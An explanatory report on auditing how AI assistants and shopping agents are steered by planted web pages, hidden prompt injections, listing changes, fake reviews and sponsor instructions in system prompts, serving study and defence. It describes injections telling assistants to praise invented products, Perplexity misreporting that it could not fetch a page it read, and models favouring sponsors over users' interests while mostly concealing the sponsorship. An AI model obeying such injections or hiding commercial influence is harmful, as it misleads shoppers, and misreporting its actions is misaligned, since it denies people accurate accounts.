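An auditor can test whether ChatGPT or Google will find a page by publishing one. Academic researchers, a BBC reporter and several marketing firms have done this with products and facts they invented.

### Fake cameras on Bing

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) tested the early 2024 versions of Perplexity and Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They put 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news stories on their research group's own website. Some pages contained indirect prompt injections (commands to the model) that human visitors couldn't see.

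In one test, researchers asked Bing Copilot to choose among several real and invented cameras. It recommended an invented camera 34.0% of the time without an injection and 59.4% with one, a steering effect of 25.4 percentage points. The rate for real cameras from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm was 57.9% in both cases. An answer could recommend several cameras, so the rate for the invented camera could rise without lowering the rate for real ones.

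In a test with only invented cameras, Bing always recommended both camera A and camera B when neither page had an injection. After the researchers added an injection to A's page, Bing recommended A 2.5 times as often as B. A's rate had been 100% before the injection, so this advantage came entirely from Bing recommending B less often. An auditor who tracked only the promoted product would have found no steering effect.

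The pages were too obscure to rank for an ordinary question such as "which camera should I buy?", so the researchers told the assistant in their questions to look on their site. Their camera results, much like FORGE's, therefore measure uptake but not exposure.

They also ran one test with pages that already ranked well. Their group's website and its page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, appeared in the top five results for the group's web address. They added an injection to the GitHub page saying that the page was the only reliable source about the group. Depending on the language model, Perplexity read the page in seven or eight of ten runs. Whenever it did, it repeated the planted sentence.

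### When every seller does it

Nestaas and colleagues then asked for recommendations among four invented books and varied how many of the four pages had an injection. The labels on their charts seem to give the change in a book's recommendation rate when its page adds an injection, in percentage points:

| Rivals already using an injection | Bing Copilot | Perplexity, default model | Perplexity, Mistral Large | Perplexity, Claude 3 Opus |
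|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +18 | −5 |
| 1 | +32 | +26 | +29 | +17 |
| 2 | +28 | +41 | +28 | −7 |
| 3 | −16 | −5 | −32 | −99 |

The researchers call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller gains by manipulating the assistant whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if none had. Their results fit the claim that all end up worse off. When all four pages had injections, the assistants recommended the books less often than when none did, and Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend any.

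The first part doesn't quite fit, because if the labels mean what they seem to, a seller whose three rivals all use injections does better by staying honest. Claude 3 Opus's rate fell by 99 points, so it must have recommended the one clean book at least 99% of the time. The first seller to use an injection also gains little or nothing in three of the four systems. That seller may still have a reason to use one, because when Perplexity recommended only one book, it was almost always one with an injection.

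### One hidden instruction, twelve assistants

Two years later, most assistants resisted a crude injection. For Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, marketers made a fake review page for nonexistent earbuds and gave each of twelve assistants its own copy on 10 and 11 June 2026. Each page had a hidden instruction to call the earbuds the best available and add a tag unique to that page. The marketers used server logs to check which assistants fetched their page, and the tags to check which ones obeyed.

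Nine of the twelve assistants fetched the page. Mistral obeyed the page's hidden instruction right after summarising its complaints about the battery. Claude, Grok and Kimi warned the user about the instruction. Eleven of the twelve got only one run, so an assistant that obeys such instructions half the time would have had an even chance of passing.

The page also stated, without evidence, that the battery fails after about three months. Four of the eight assistants that answered from the page repeated this as fact, and the other four expressed doubts. Plain false text seems to have worked better here than a hidden command, although the two outcomes aren't directly comparable.

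The logs were important because the assistants' own accounts were unreliable. Perplexity replied that it couldn't retrieve the page, but it had fetched the page twice, and its suggested follow-up questions repeated the battery claim.

Search Engine World pasted the link into each chat, so the test didn't involve search. Kong, Wang and colleagues also supplied the links in the main tests of *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026). They published six pages for each of 80 invented products, one original and five rewritten by different GEO methods, and asked three assistants to rank each set of six. Pages rewritten by the CORE method came first for 76% of products on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini, compared with 17% expected by chance. The ChatGPT figure may be inflated, because the researchers had used ChatGPT's rankings to improve CORE's text.

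The order of the links also had a large effect, as it had in Kumar and Lakkaraju's work on coffee machines. When prices were equal, CORE came first on ChatGPT for 73.8% of products with the links in one fixed order and for 93.8% with the order reversed.

### Getting found

A page on the live web can influence a shopper only if a search engine visits it, adds it to its index, ranks it highly enough for the assistant to read, and doesn't remove it as spam. The provider may have further defences that outsiders don't know about. Only a test that relies on the assistant's own search covers all these steps and defences.

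Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran such a test on ten assistants. They invented a concept and posted articles about it on public platforms. The articles contained unique names, phrases and numbers that the researchers could later look for in the assistants' answers. Eight of the ten assistants cited the articles within seven days. The first citations appeared between 24 hours and more than five days after publication, so a single check the next day would have missed many of them.

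Where Liu and colleagues posted their articles made a large difference. On platforms that the assistants already cited often, articles appeared in answers sooner than matched articles posted elsewhere. No assistant cited the researchers' self-hosted pages within a week, even after 40 posts. The researchers do not claim that this method can reliably change recommendations.

Success can also be temporary. In November 2024, the search-software company SE Ranking launched 20 new websites with 100 AI-written articles each. PPC Land reports that the articles ranked at first but had disappeared from Google's results after three months. A test that ended after a few weeks would have missed this.

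### Hot dogs and deodorant

In February 2026, BBC reporter Thomas Germain falsely claimed on his own website that he was a champion hot-dog eater. Google and ChatGPT repeated his invented ranking of technology journalists within 24 hours. Claude did not, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Germain described the test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

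This shows that a single page can get through the whole process. But hardly anyone searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so Germain's page had almost no competition. A page about the best phone would compete with thousands of others.

In summer 2026, the marketer Deana Burke used a fictional deodorant, Morrowen, to test both narrow and broad questions. Dataiads, which sells product-data services, reports that she first collected about 8,700 answers from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The real brand Native appeared in 81% of the answers about natural deodorant. She then published a three-page website and one article, and left them alone for 30 days.

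Morrowen first appeared after about three weeks. By the end, ChatGPT recommended it first in all four answers to two narrow questions. On 13 broader questions, such as which deodorant is best, Native remained the most common first choice. Claude and Gemini never named Morrowen. ChatGPT didn't name it when web browsing was off, which suggests that its recommendations came from search and not from training.

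Even if the answers were independent, a result of four out of four is consistent with a true rate as low as 40%. Two questions also can't represent everything shoppers ask about deodorant.

### The paperweight company

Mateusz Makosiewicz of Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software, invented a luxury paperweight brand called Xarumei and asked eight AI products 56 questions about it (*I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, 2025). He then published three conflicting false stories about the brand on a blog, Reddit and Medium, along with an official FAQ, and asked the questions again. Models such as Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted details in 37–39% of their answers, while the two ChatGPT models did so in less than 7%.

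Only the planted story named Xarumei's founder as Jennifer Lawson, so an answer that names her almost certainly drew on it, and this part of the test doesn't need a control brand. Makosiewicz also concluded that AI prefers detailed lies to the official truth, but his test provides much weaker support for this.

Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else* points out that 49 of the 56 questions were leading, such as one that asked for the defect rate of Xarumei's glass paperweights. The false stories answered such questions with names and numbers, but the company's FAQ often declined to give details. Xarumei also had no history to mark its website as more official than the others. A fairer test would give the true and false pages equally specific answers and ask neutral questions.

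Ahrefs has a commercial interest in the result, since its article recommends the company's own product for tracking what AI says about a brand. Lawrence Hitches, who sells AI search consulting, has a similar interest. He ranked himself among the best search agencies in Sydney on his own website and appeared in AI answers within two weeks. He then got a similar result with a fake landscaping site, as he describes in Search Engine Land's *What 4 AI search experiments reveal about attribution and buying decisions*. He used no control sites. Marketing firms benefit when companies believe that AI answers are easy to change, and they have little reason to publish tests that had no effect.

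### What else changed during the test

A published page is available to every account, so a live test usually compares answers from before and after publication. Anything else that changed in between may be mistaken for an effect of the page.

The assistant itself often changes. In April 2024, Bing Copilot began reading thousands of characters of Nestaas and colleagues' pages instead of about 400. No Fluff's *AI Search Visibility Study 2026* (2026) reports that a marketing firm's weekly ChatGPT mentions fell from 29 to 10 after OpenAI released new models on 3 and 5 March. Every other brand the firm tracked also lost mentions. A firm that had published a page that week and tracked only its own brand might have blamed the page for the drop.

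News coverage can also contaminate the results. After the BBC published Germain's story, Gizmodo found that Google no longer named any hot-dog champion and mentioned a "misinformation case" when pressed. ChatGPT linked to his page along with coverage of the hoax. A Business Insider reporter tried to take his title with her own page and failed. Germain thinks she probably failed because the BBC article and other posts had strengthened his claim, even though the article said it was false. The coverage may therefore have helped the claim at first and hurt it later.

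Auditors can reduce this problem by finishing their measurements before they publicise the test. They can't prevent model updates, but they can try to subtract their effect from the results.

### Subtracting the background change

Suppose an auditor publishes a page for Tessivac (the invented vacuum brand) and nothing for a similar small brand, which acts as a control. Before and after publication, the auditor asks an assistant the same shopping questions and counts how often it recommends each brand:

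| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessivac | 2% | 20% | +18 pp |
| Control brand | 3% | 6% | +3 pp |

The control brand rose by 3 points without a new page, so the auditor subtracts that from Tessivac's rise:

effect = (20 − 2) − (6 − 3) = 15 pp

This method is called difference-in-differences. With 200 independent answers for each of the four percentages, the 95% interval runs from about 8 to 22 points. Subtracting the control removes the shared change but adds the control's noise, so the interval is wider than for a simple before-and-after comparison.

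The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that Tessivac would also have risen by 3 points if the auditor hadn't published the page. Nobody can observe this directly, but the auditor can check whether the two brands rose and fell together in the weeks before publication. They may not have, because the same change can affect brands differently. After OpenAI's March updates, No Fluff's mentions fell by 66% and another firm's by 16%, so neither would have been a good control for the other.

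The page must also not affect the control brand. If both brands compete for a place in the same answers, Tessivac's gain may push the control brand out. Suppose the control brand reached 6% but would have reached 8% without the page. The background rise would then be 5 points, and the page's true effect would be 13 points, not 15. A control from another product category avoids this problem but may be less likely to follow the same trend as Tessivac.

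Several control brands are better than one, and the auditor can randomise the publication dates as well as the choice of brands. With five brands and five weeks, the auditor could publish a page for a different brand each week, in random order. A model update would usually affect all five brands in the same week, while an effect of the pages should follow each brand's publication date.

There are 120 possible orders. The auditor can calculate the average rise after publication for the real order, then repeat the calculation as if each of the other 119 had been used. If the pages did nothing, the real order would produce the largest rise only about once in 120 tries. Assistants may take from a day to three weeks to find a page, so the auditor has to choose in advance how long after publication to measure. Otherwise, it would be easy to pick the week with the largest rise.

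Finally, the auditor can take the page down and keep asking. If Tessivac falls back to about 5% while the control brand stays at 6%, the page probably caused the rise. If Tessivac stays at 20%, the page may never have mattered, the search engine may still have a saved copy, or other websites may have repeated the content.

### Is it acceptable to publish false pages?

Researchers disagree about whether to publish test pages on the live web. The Cornell Tech team refused to do it and altered search results instead. Nestaas and colleagues considered live pages acceptable because theirs ranked too low to reach anyone who didn't ask for the site by name, and none of the pages portrayed a real company as dangerous.

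Germain chose hot dogs partly because calling himself the best technology reporter seemed "maybe not ethical", and he got permission from the real journalists he named. But even a harmless joke can spread. Germain also invented a list of hula-hooping traffic police, and when the Scientific American host searched for it during their interview, Google's AI Overview presented the officers as real.

Other invented subjects could do more harm. Makosiewicz's blog post included fake endorsements from Emma Stone and Elon Musk, and he posted false stories on Reddit and Medium, where other people could read them. Burke advertised Morrowen for sensitive skin, and in one answer ChatGPT listed it above a real, clinically tested brand. A shopper with eczema could have wasted time looking for Morrowen, and the real company could have lost a sale.

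Researchers also differ on whether to tell providers about their tests. Nestaas and colleagues informed the affected companies in March 2024, and Microsoft added protections to Bing. Those protections made the experiment harder to repeat but presumably helped users. Search Engine World gave no advance notice, arguing that the technique was already public and the page was harmless.

Auditors can avoid deception by publishing true information. In its *GEO Experiment*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive published its real staff retention rate to counter a claim about high turnover. Perplexity cited the figure the same day, though the citations later disappeared. This kind of test can measure how quickly an assistant finds new information, but not whether it would reject a lie.

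The safest subjects for false pages are usually the least informative. A false page about a question nobody asks puts no shoppers at risk, but it has few competitors, so it will probably do better than it would in a real market. It therefore makes sense to study uptake with saved pages first and publish false ones only to answer the remaining questions, such as whether the assistant's search finds them. The auditor should keep such a test short and take the pages down afterwards.

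## Randomising listings, ratings and reviews for shopping agents

A shopping agent often chooses from a shop's own listings instead of pages from across the web. Products near the top of a real shop's page also tend to have more reviews, better ratings and more badges, so it's hard to tell which of these advantages led the agent to choose one. The Markup had the same difficulty with Amazon's house brands. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by building a mock shop where they could change every listing at random.

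### The mock shop

The shop displays eight real products of one kind, such as toothpaste or office lamps, in two rows of four. The agent looks at a screenshot, explains its reasoning and puts one product in the cart. It is told only that the shopper wants a good product and has no particular requirements.

Before each shopping trip, a program changed the page:

- It shuffled the positions of the eight products.
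- It multiplied each price by a random factor, which was between 0.74 and 1.35 about two thirds of the time.
- It moved each rating up or down by as much as 80% of its distance from five stars, so a product with 4.5 stars could have anything from 4.1 to 4.9.
- It multiplied each number of reviews by a random factor, usually between about 0.4 and 2.7.
- It put a "Sponsored" tag on one to four products, an "Overall Pick" badge on one of the others, and a tag with the number of items left in stock on one of the rest.

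A badge that has no effect can still seem to increase purchases if a shop doesn't assign it at random. For example, an agent might choose among eight products, buying each of the two strong ones on 26% of trips and each of the six weaker ones on 8%. If the shop gives its badge to one of the strong products 90% of the time, the agent will buy the badged product on 24.2% of trips and the average product without a badge on 10.8%, so the badge will seem to add 13 percentage points. If the shop assigns the badge at random, both figures will be 12.5%.

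Changing everything at once is also efficient, because each purchase provides evidence about every attribute. The researchers needed fewer than 4,000 purchases per model to estimate all the effects together.

### From choices to effects

To separate the effects, Allouah and colleagues fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of how people choose between products. It gives each product a score:

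score = product's own appeal + position + badges + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews)

The product's own appeal covers whatever the program didn't change, such as the brand, the photo and the title. The model then turns the scores into shares of purchases:

share of product j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all eight products

We can think of exp(score) as a product's weight. If eight products have equal weights, each gets 1/8 of purchases, or 12.5%. A cue that doubles one product's weight raises its share to 2/9, or 22.2%, and lowers the other seven products' shares to 11.1% each.

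A cue's effect depends on the product's starting share. Doubling a product's weight adds 1.9 percentage points if its share is 2%, but 16.7 if its share is 50%. An auditor who tests a cue on a popular brand therefore can't expect it to add as many points for Tessivac (the invented vacuum brand).

The model also assumes that a product takes sales from all its competitors in proportion to their shares, but a cheap vacuum with a new badge probably takes more sales from other cheap vacuums than their shares would predict.

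Some products never sold. The estimates are based on about 6.4 to 6.9 products per page instead of eight, apparently because the model can't estimate the appeal of products the agent never buys. The results may not apply to such products, which could include many small brands.

### What changed the agents' choices

The table gives the new share of trips on which the agent buys a product it would otherwise buy on 10% of trips. The researchers ran these tests in August 2025.

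| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved from the second row to the first | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Low-stock tag | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

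(The figures for row, reviews, price and low stock are conversions of the published estimates.)

The badge was worth far more to a seller than a discount. A seller who got it could have raised the price by 92% with Claude Sonnet 4, 65% with GPT-4.1 or 138% with Gemini 2.5 Flash without losing sales. Outsiders usually can't give themselves such a badge, but they can try to meet the shop's criteria for it.

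No position was best for every model. If Claude Sonnet 4 bought a product on 4.5% of trips when it was listed in the bottom right corner, moving it to the middle of the top row raised that share about fivefold. Moving it to the top left corner raised the share by only half as much.

The "Sponsored" tag lowered sales, but sellers buy advertisements mainly for the position. If the effects of tag and position add up, moving a product from the second row to a sponsored place in the top row would still raise its share of sales from 10% to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% with GPT-4.1, but only to about 11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tag's penalty is uncertain for Claude Sonnet 4, with a 95% interval running from almost nothing to a loss of about two percentage points.

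Position and badges still mattered when the agents received a plain text list instead of screenshots, so these effects don't come only from the way the models read screenshots. Telling the agents to ignore position didn't remove its effect. Telling them to prioritise price made them much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, so a shopper's own instructions can reduce some kinds of steering.

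Unlike Allouah and colleagues, the MIT Media Lab also tested human shoppers. In ABxLab, it varied prices, ratings and psychological nudges for 17 agents in more than 80,000 experiments, and found that people were far less sensitive than the agents to these signals and to the order of the products.

### Choices with a right answer

Preferring a better-rated product isn't necessarily a mistake. To find clear mistakes, Allouah and colleagues also filled the shop with eight listings that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or slightly better rated. An agent choosing at random would miss the better listing 87.5% of the time.

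| How often the agent missed the best listing | 1% cheaper | Rated 0.1 stars higher |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Some agents overlooked the difference. Others noticed it but dismissed the lower price as a display error or said they preferred the standard price.

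The choice model predicts these results poorly. It predicts that Claude Sonnet 4 would buy the product with a 1% discount on only 12.7% of trips, barely more than chance, but the agent bought it on 99.5%. When listings are otherwise identical, agents seem to use any difference as a tiebreaker, as Chu and Hou found with familiar brand names. The estimates in the first table describe pages where products differ in many ways, so they are unreliable for predicting choices between nearly identical products.

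Newer models generally did better, but Claude Sonnet 4 was worse than Claude Sonnet 3.7 at spotting the higher rating. Science Says' *What biases AI agents to choose your product*, a newsletter summary of a later version of the research, gives failure rates on the 1% discount of 4.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% for GPT-5.1. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore failed more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4.

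An update can also change which products sell. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one, the model's slight preference for the bottom row became a clear preference for the top row. One Fitbit watch's share fell by 25 percentage points, though its listing hadn't changed. A model's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the top row more in late September 2025 than in early August, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change over the same period.

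### When a seller rewrites the listing

The mock shop can also test what happens when a seller responds. In each of the eight categories, the researchers picked one product at random from those that had sold at least once. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite its title to appeal to the buying agent, using only the product's real features. They ran the same 200 shopping trips before and after the change, with the same shuffles, so only the title differed.

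On average, the new title raised the product's share by 2.7 points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A few large gains account for most of these averages, such as 21.8 points for a mousepad with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 for a phone cover with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The change was not statistically significant in three quarters of the product and model combinations. If we exclude the two largest gains the researchers list for each model, the other six categories average about one point for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and slightly less than zero for Claude Sonnet 4.

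The insignificant results don't prove that those titles had no effect, because a test with 200 trips per arm would usually miss a gain of five points. However, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 the agent's sales figures for all eight products, which most sellers lack.

Some large gains may be reasonable. Science Says describes a test in which agents looked for an office lamp and the researchers changed one lamp's title from "SUNMORY Floor Lamps for Living Room" to "SUNMORY Office Floor Lamp". The lamp's share rose by 80 percentage points with GPT-5.1, 52 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 41 with Claude Opus 4.5. The new title matches the request, and a human shopper might also have skipped the old one. The shift is warranted only if the lamp suits an office.

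Most rewrites probably achieve much less. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) tested methods for rewriting web documents across several tasks and subjects and found most of them largely ineffective. Moving a document higher in the material the model reads helped significantly more. *E-GEO* (2025), a test with 13,746 detailed shopping requests, found that automatically tuned rewriting instructions clearly beat 15 hand-written methods. This seems more favourable to rewriting, but it shows little if the hand-written methods have little effect themselves. The two results are consistent if generic advice rarely works and text tuned against a particular kind of model sometimes does.

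*C-SEO Bench* also found that the overall gains shrank as more authors used the methods. The choice model shows why. If one of eight equal sellers doubles its product's weight, its share rises from 12.5% to 22.2%. If four sellers do it, each gets 16.7%, and the other four fall to 8.3%. If all eight do it, each returns to 12.5%. Each seller still has a reason to join in, because a lone holdout would get only 6.7%.

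### The 80% success rate of CORE

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report much larger numbers in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*. They developed CORE, the rewriting method that Kong and colleagues later tested on live pages. Their benchmark, ProductBench, covers 200 products in each of 15 categories, with the top ten Amazon results for each product. They added text to the listing of the last product in each list and asked a model to rank all ten. With the most effective kind of text, the product came first in 80.3% of cases and reached the top three in 86.6%, averaged over GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3.

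Without the added text, the success rate was 0%. Jin and colleagues explain that the models mostly kept the order of the list, so the last product had almost no chance. Starting from last place makes the contrast as large as possible. The owner of a product that already came second would learn little from the 80% figure, because that product could gain only one place.

CORE also tested each draft of its text on the model, compared the resulting ranking with the target ranking and revised the text until the two were similar enough. A real seller could do this only by testing against the same assistant with the same competitors. The University of Illinois guide *How to Test Whether Your Product Descriptions Influence AI Shopping Recommendations* describes the team's figures as upper reference points.

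Like FORGE, ProductBench measures only uptake. A control arm with neutral text of the same length would show whether a longer listing helps regardless of its content.

### Fake reviews: scores, counts and text

Fake five-star reviews change both a product's rating and its number of reviews, which Allouah and colleagues measured separately. Suppose Tessivac has 50 reviews and an average of 4.4 stars. In a shop that uses a simple average, ten fake five-star reviews would raise the rating to 4.5 and the number of reviews by 20%. According to the choice model, these changes would raise a product's share from 10% to about 16% with Claude Sonnet 4, 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 23% with GPT-4.1. A product with 1,000 reviews would need 200 fake ones for the same change in its rating, so new products are much cheaper to promote this way.

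This calculation covers only the numbers on the page. The mock shop displayed no review text, so the calculation can't show whether an agent would believe a detailed but invented review of a vacuum's battery.

One of CORE's methods comes closer by adding text that reads like a customer's account of buying the product and comparing it with alternatives. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 responded more to this style, while GPT-4o and Claude 4 responded more to text written as reasoning about the choice. Under the University of Illinois guide, sellers should keep all additions truthful, but a seller who writes as a customer is already deceiving the reader.

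Even so, CORE adds one tuned passage to a listing, which is different from adding one review to hundreds of genuine ones. Sumsub (2025), an identity-verification company, describes a marketplace simulated by Microsoft and Arizona State University in which sellers manipulated buying agents with several tactics, including fake reviews. If those reviews also changed the rating, we can't tell from the sellers' success what the review text contributed.

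None of these experiments isolates the effect of a planted review's wording. An auditor could do so by giving an agent a listing with, say, 20 genuine reviews and replacing one with a fake review in the treatment arm and a bland review of the same length in the control arm. Both arms would display the same rating and number of reviews. Randomising the position of the replaced review would show whether agents read beyond the first few. The auditor could then repeat the test with two, five and ten fakes.

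### Persuasion and a fake deal

Sellers also use claims of authority and popularity, and auditors can vary the strength of these claims. Chu and Hou wrote three versions of each for skincare products. The mildest authority claim mentioned a dermatologist's input, and the strongest added a university partnership, a journal publication and an award. The stronger versions are also longer and more specific, so if they work better, the prestige may not be the reason.

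*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) used tasks with correct answers to measure the harm. When models reviewed academic papers, adding a prestigious affiliation reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 32.5%. Claims of authority or popularity, and phrases about a sale ending soon, also made models less reliable at shopping. But urgency doesn't always increase sales. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, the low-stock tag reduced sales with Gemini 2.5 Flash and had no clear effect with the other two models.

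*AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, November 2026) reports on 6,156 Christmas shopping trips by nine AI models. Only Claude Opus never bought the fake deal. If each model made the same number of trips, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average. Claude Opus would have made about 684 trips without buying the fake deal, which puts its true rate of buying it below about 0.5% under the test conditions.

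The 37% purchase rate doesn't measure how much the deal steered agents, because an agent might have bought the same product at its normal price on many of those shopping trips. Still, if the deal was as obviously fake as the headline describes, an agent should have refused it even if it would otherwise have bought the product, and the purchase rate is a fair measure of how often agents failed to do so.

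### Supported and unsupported claims

An audit of rewritten listings also needs to separate true additions from false ones. In their live test, Kong and colleagues checked numbers in the rewritten descriptions against the products' specifications, but they did not check claims without numbers, such as "dermatologists recommend it".

In *GroundedGEO*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2026) checked every kind of claim. For each of 50 shopping queries, they compiled a file of evidence from the product's official listing, customer reviews and certification registries. They then wrote several versions of the product's description. One contained only basic facts, while others added claims the file supported, similar claims it didn't support, or irrelevant details of about the same length. Another attributed unsupported claims to outside sources.

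Researchers asked language models to rank the product among five, without showing them the evidence for its claims. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, ranked the product about 0.3 places higher with unsupported claims than with the basic description. Supported claims and irrelevant details made no significant difference, which suggests that length alone doesn't explain the gain. Sellers who invent claims can choose whatever best fits the query, unlike honest sellers, who are limited to the facts. The effect was weak in MiMo-v2.5 and not significant in GLM-5.3-Flash.

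Xia and colleagues then tried to correct the rankings by subtracting a penalty from each product's relevance score:

corrected score = original score − 40 × share of relevant claims without support

A product with a score of 85 and three relevant claims would drop to 45 if the file supported none of them, or to about 72 if it supported two. When the penalty was based on the researchers' own labels for each claim, products with unsupported claims reached the top three 43% of the time, down from 65% without the penalty. The rate for products with supported claims stayed at 75%.

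However, the unsupported claims didn't work on the model that gave these scores. Before any penalty, the product reached the top three 84% of the time with the basic description and only 65% of the time with unsupported claims. The test therefore shows that the penalty can single out the right listings, but not that it can undo a successful manipulation.

The result also depends on the file of evidence. When the researchers left a description unchanged but added records confirming its unsupported claims, its rate rose from 43% back to 65%. When they removed the records behind honest claims, the penalty pushed down honest products by about 31 points on their measure of false suppression. A claim counts as "unsupported" whenever the file contains no support for it, so a new company with a truly waterproof product and no reviews yet would look the same as a company lying about its product.

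Automated claim checking is another weak point. Two people who independently labelled 370 claims agreed on 329, but none of the three language models Xia and colleagues tested met their preset reliability standard. The best model caught 82% of the unsupported claims and the worst caught 27%. The models mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims rather than rejecting supported ones.

Dishonest sellers can also manipulate the evidence. Xia and colleagues cite a US Federal Trade Commission case in which Truly Organic altered another firm's organic certificate and used it as its own. Their system counts customer reviews as independent support, so a fake review that repeats a seller's false claim could make that claim count as supported. The penalty also doesn't apply to claims in the seller's own official listing, even if nobody else confirms them.

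## Paid placement: sponsored flights and drug advertisements

Most of the outsiders so far tried to change what an assistant reads without asking its provider. Advertisers pay the company that runs the assistant, and whether their money can change a recommendation depends on where the advertisement goes. There are three main arrangements:

- The company displays the advertisement beside an answer that the model wrote without seeing it. The advertisement can't change that answer, though it may change what the shopper buys.
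- The model reads the advertisement while it writes the answer.
- The company tells the model to favour its sponsors, usually in the system prompt, a set of instructions that shoppers don't see.

*Advertising in AI systems* (2025) uses the term "generative advertisements" for answers that a model bases on both the user's question and sponsored information. OpenAI says it keeps ChatGPT's advertisements separate from its answers. The two main experiments on paid placement therefore show what could happen if a company mixed advertisements into answers, not what ChatGPT does today.

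### Flights at twice the price

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking website. The system prompt listed a few sponsoring airlines and encouraged the model to prioritise them, but didn't require it. When a user asked for a flight, the model had to choose between a sponsor's flight and a non-sponsor's flight at about half the price. The researchers picked the sponsors at random for each run, so a model's preference for a particular airline couldn't explain the results.

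Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Qwen-3 Next, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. Rewording the instruction in two other ways made no significant difference.

The models also treated rich and poor users differently. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users whose messages suggested that they were well off and 48.6% of users who seemed disadvantaged. Reasoning before answering widened this gap, mainly by raising the rate for well-off users. (The paper is inconsistent about Gemini 3 Pro, giving its rate for disadvantaged users as 27% in one place and 0% in another.)

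These percentages don't measure how much sponsorship steered the recommendations, because every version of the flight test told the model about the sponsors. A model might recommend a $1,300 flight to a surgeon even without a sponsor, perhaps because it treats price as unimportant to surgeons. A control arm with the same two flights and no sponsors would show how often this happens.

To study what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues told them how much money the user had, from $400 to $200,000, and whether the website earned a commission of 1%, 10% or 20%. They then fitted this equation for each model:

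log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost / user's wealth) + γ × commission in dollars

A high β means that the model responds to the user's loss, and a high γ means that it responds to the company's gain. Most models responded to the user's loss, but their response to the commission was less consistent. Even when users could afford only the cheaper flight, the models recommended the sponsored one 21.4% of the time on average.

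In another test, the user asked to book with a specific airline that wasn't a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast always brought up the sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 did so in 88% of runs. The researchers found no false statements about prices or flight times. But on average, the models didn't mention the sponsorship in 65% of the answers that brought up the sponsored flight. Claude Opus 4.5 left it out in 98% of such answers, although it almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted.

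### What users can do about it

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated these experiments in May 2026 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten open models that Wu and colleagues hadn't tested. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of 1,000 runs, with rates from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. All ten recommended it more often to well-off users.

The user's wealth again affected GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations far more than the commission did. The model recommended the sponsored flight in 10% to 15% of runs when the user had $500, about 70% with $5,000 and around 90% with $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed these rates by only a few points. Most of the increase came between $500 and $5,000, and a user with $500 couldn't have afforded the sponsored flight.

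Maier and colleagues also report that their α for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.81, nearly matches the original 0.86, but the two values seem to be on different scales. Every α in Wu and colleagues' results lies between 0 and 1, which suggests that they converted it to a probability. Maier and colleagues' 0.81 is in log-odds, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.69.

Their main addition was to test what users could do. They added one of four short requests to the user's message and left everything else the same:

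| What the user added | Sponsored flight, ten open models | Sponsored flight, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| First list all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

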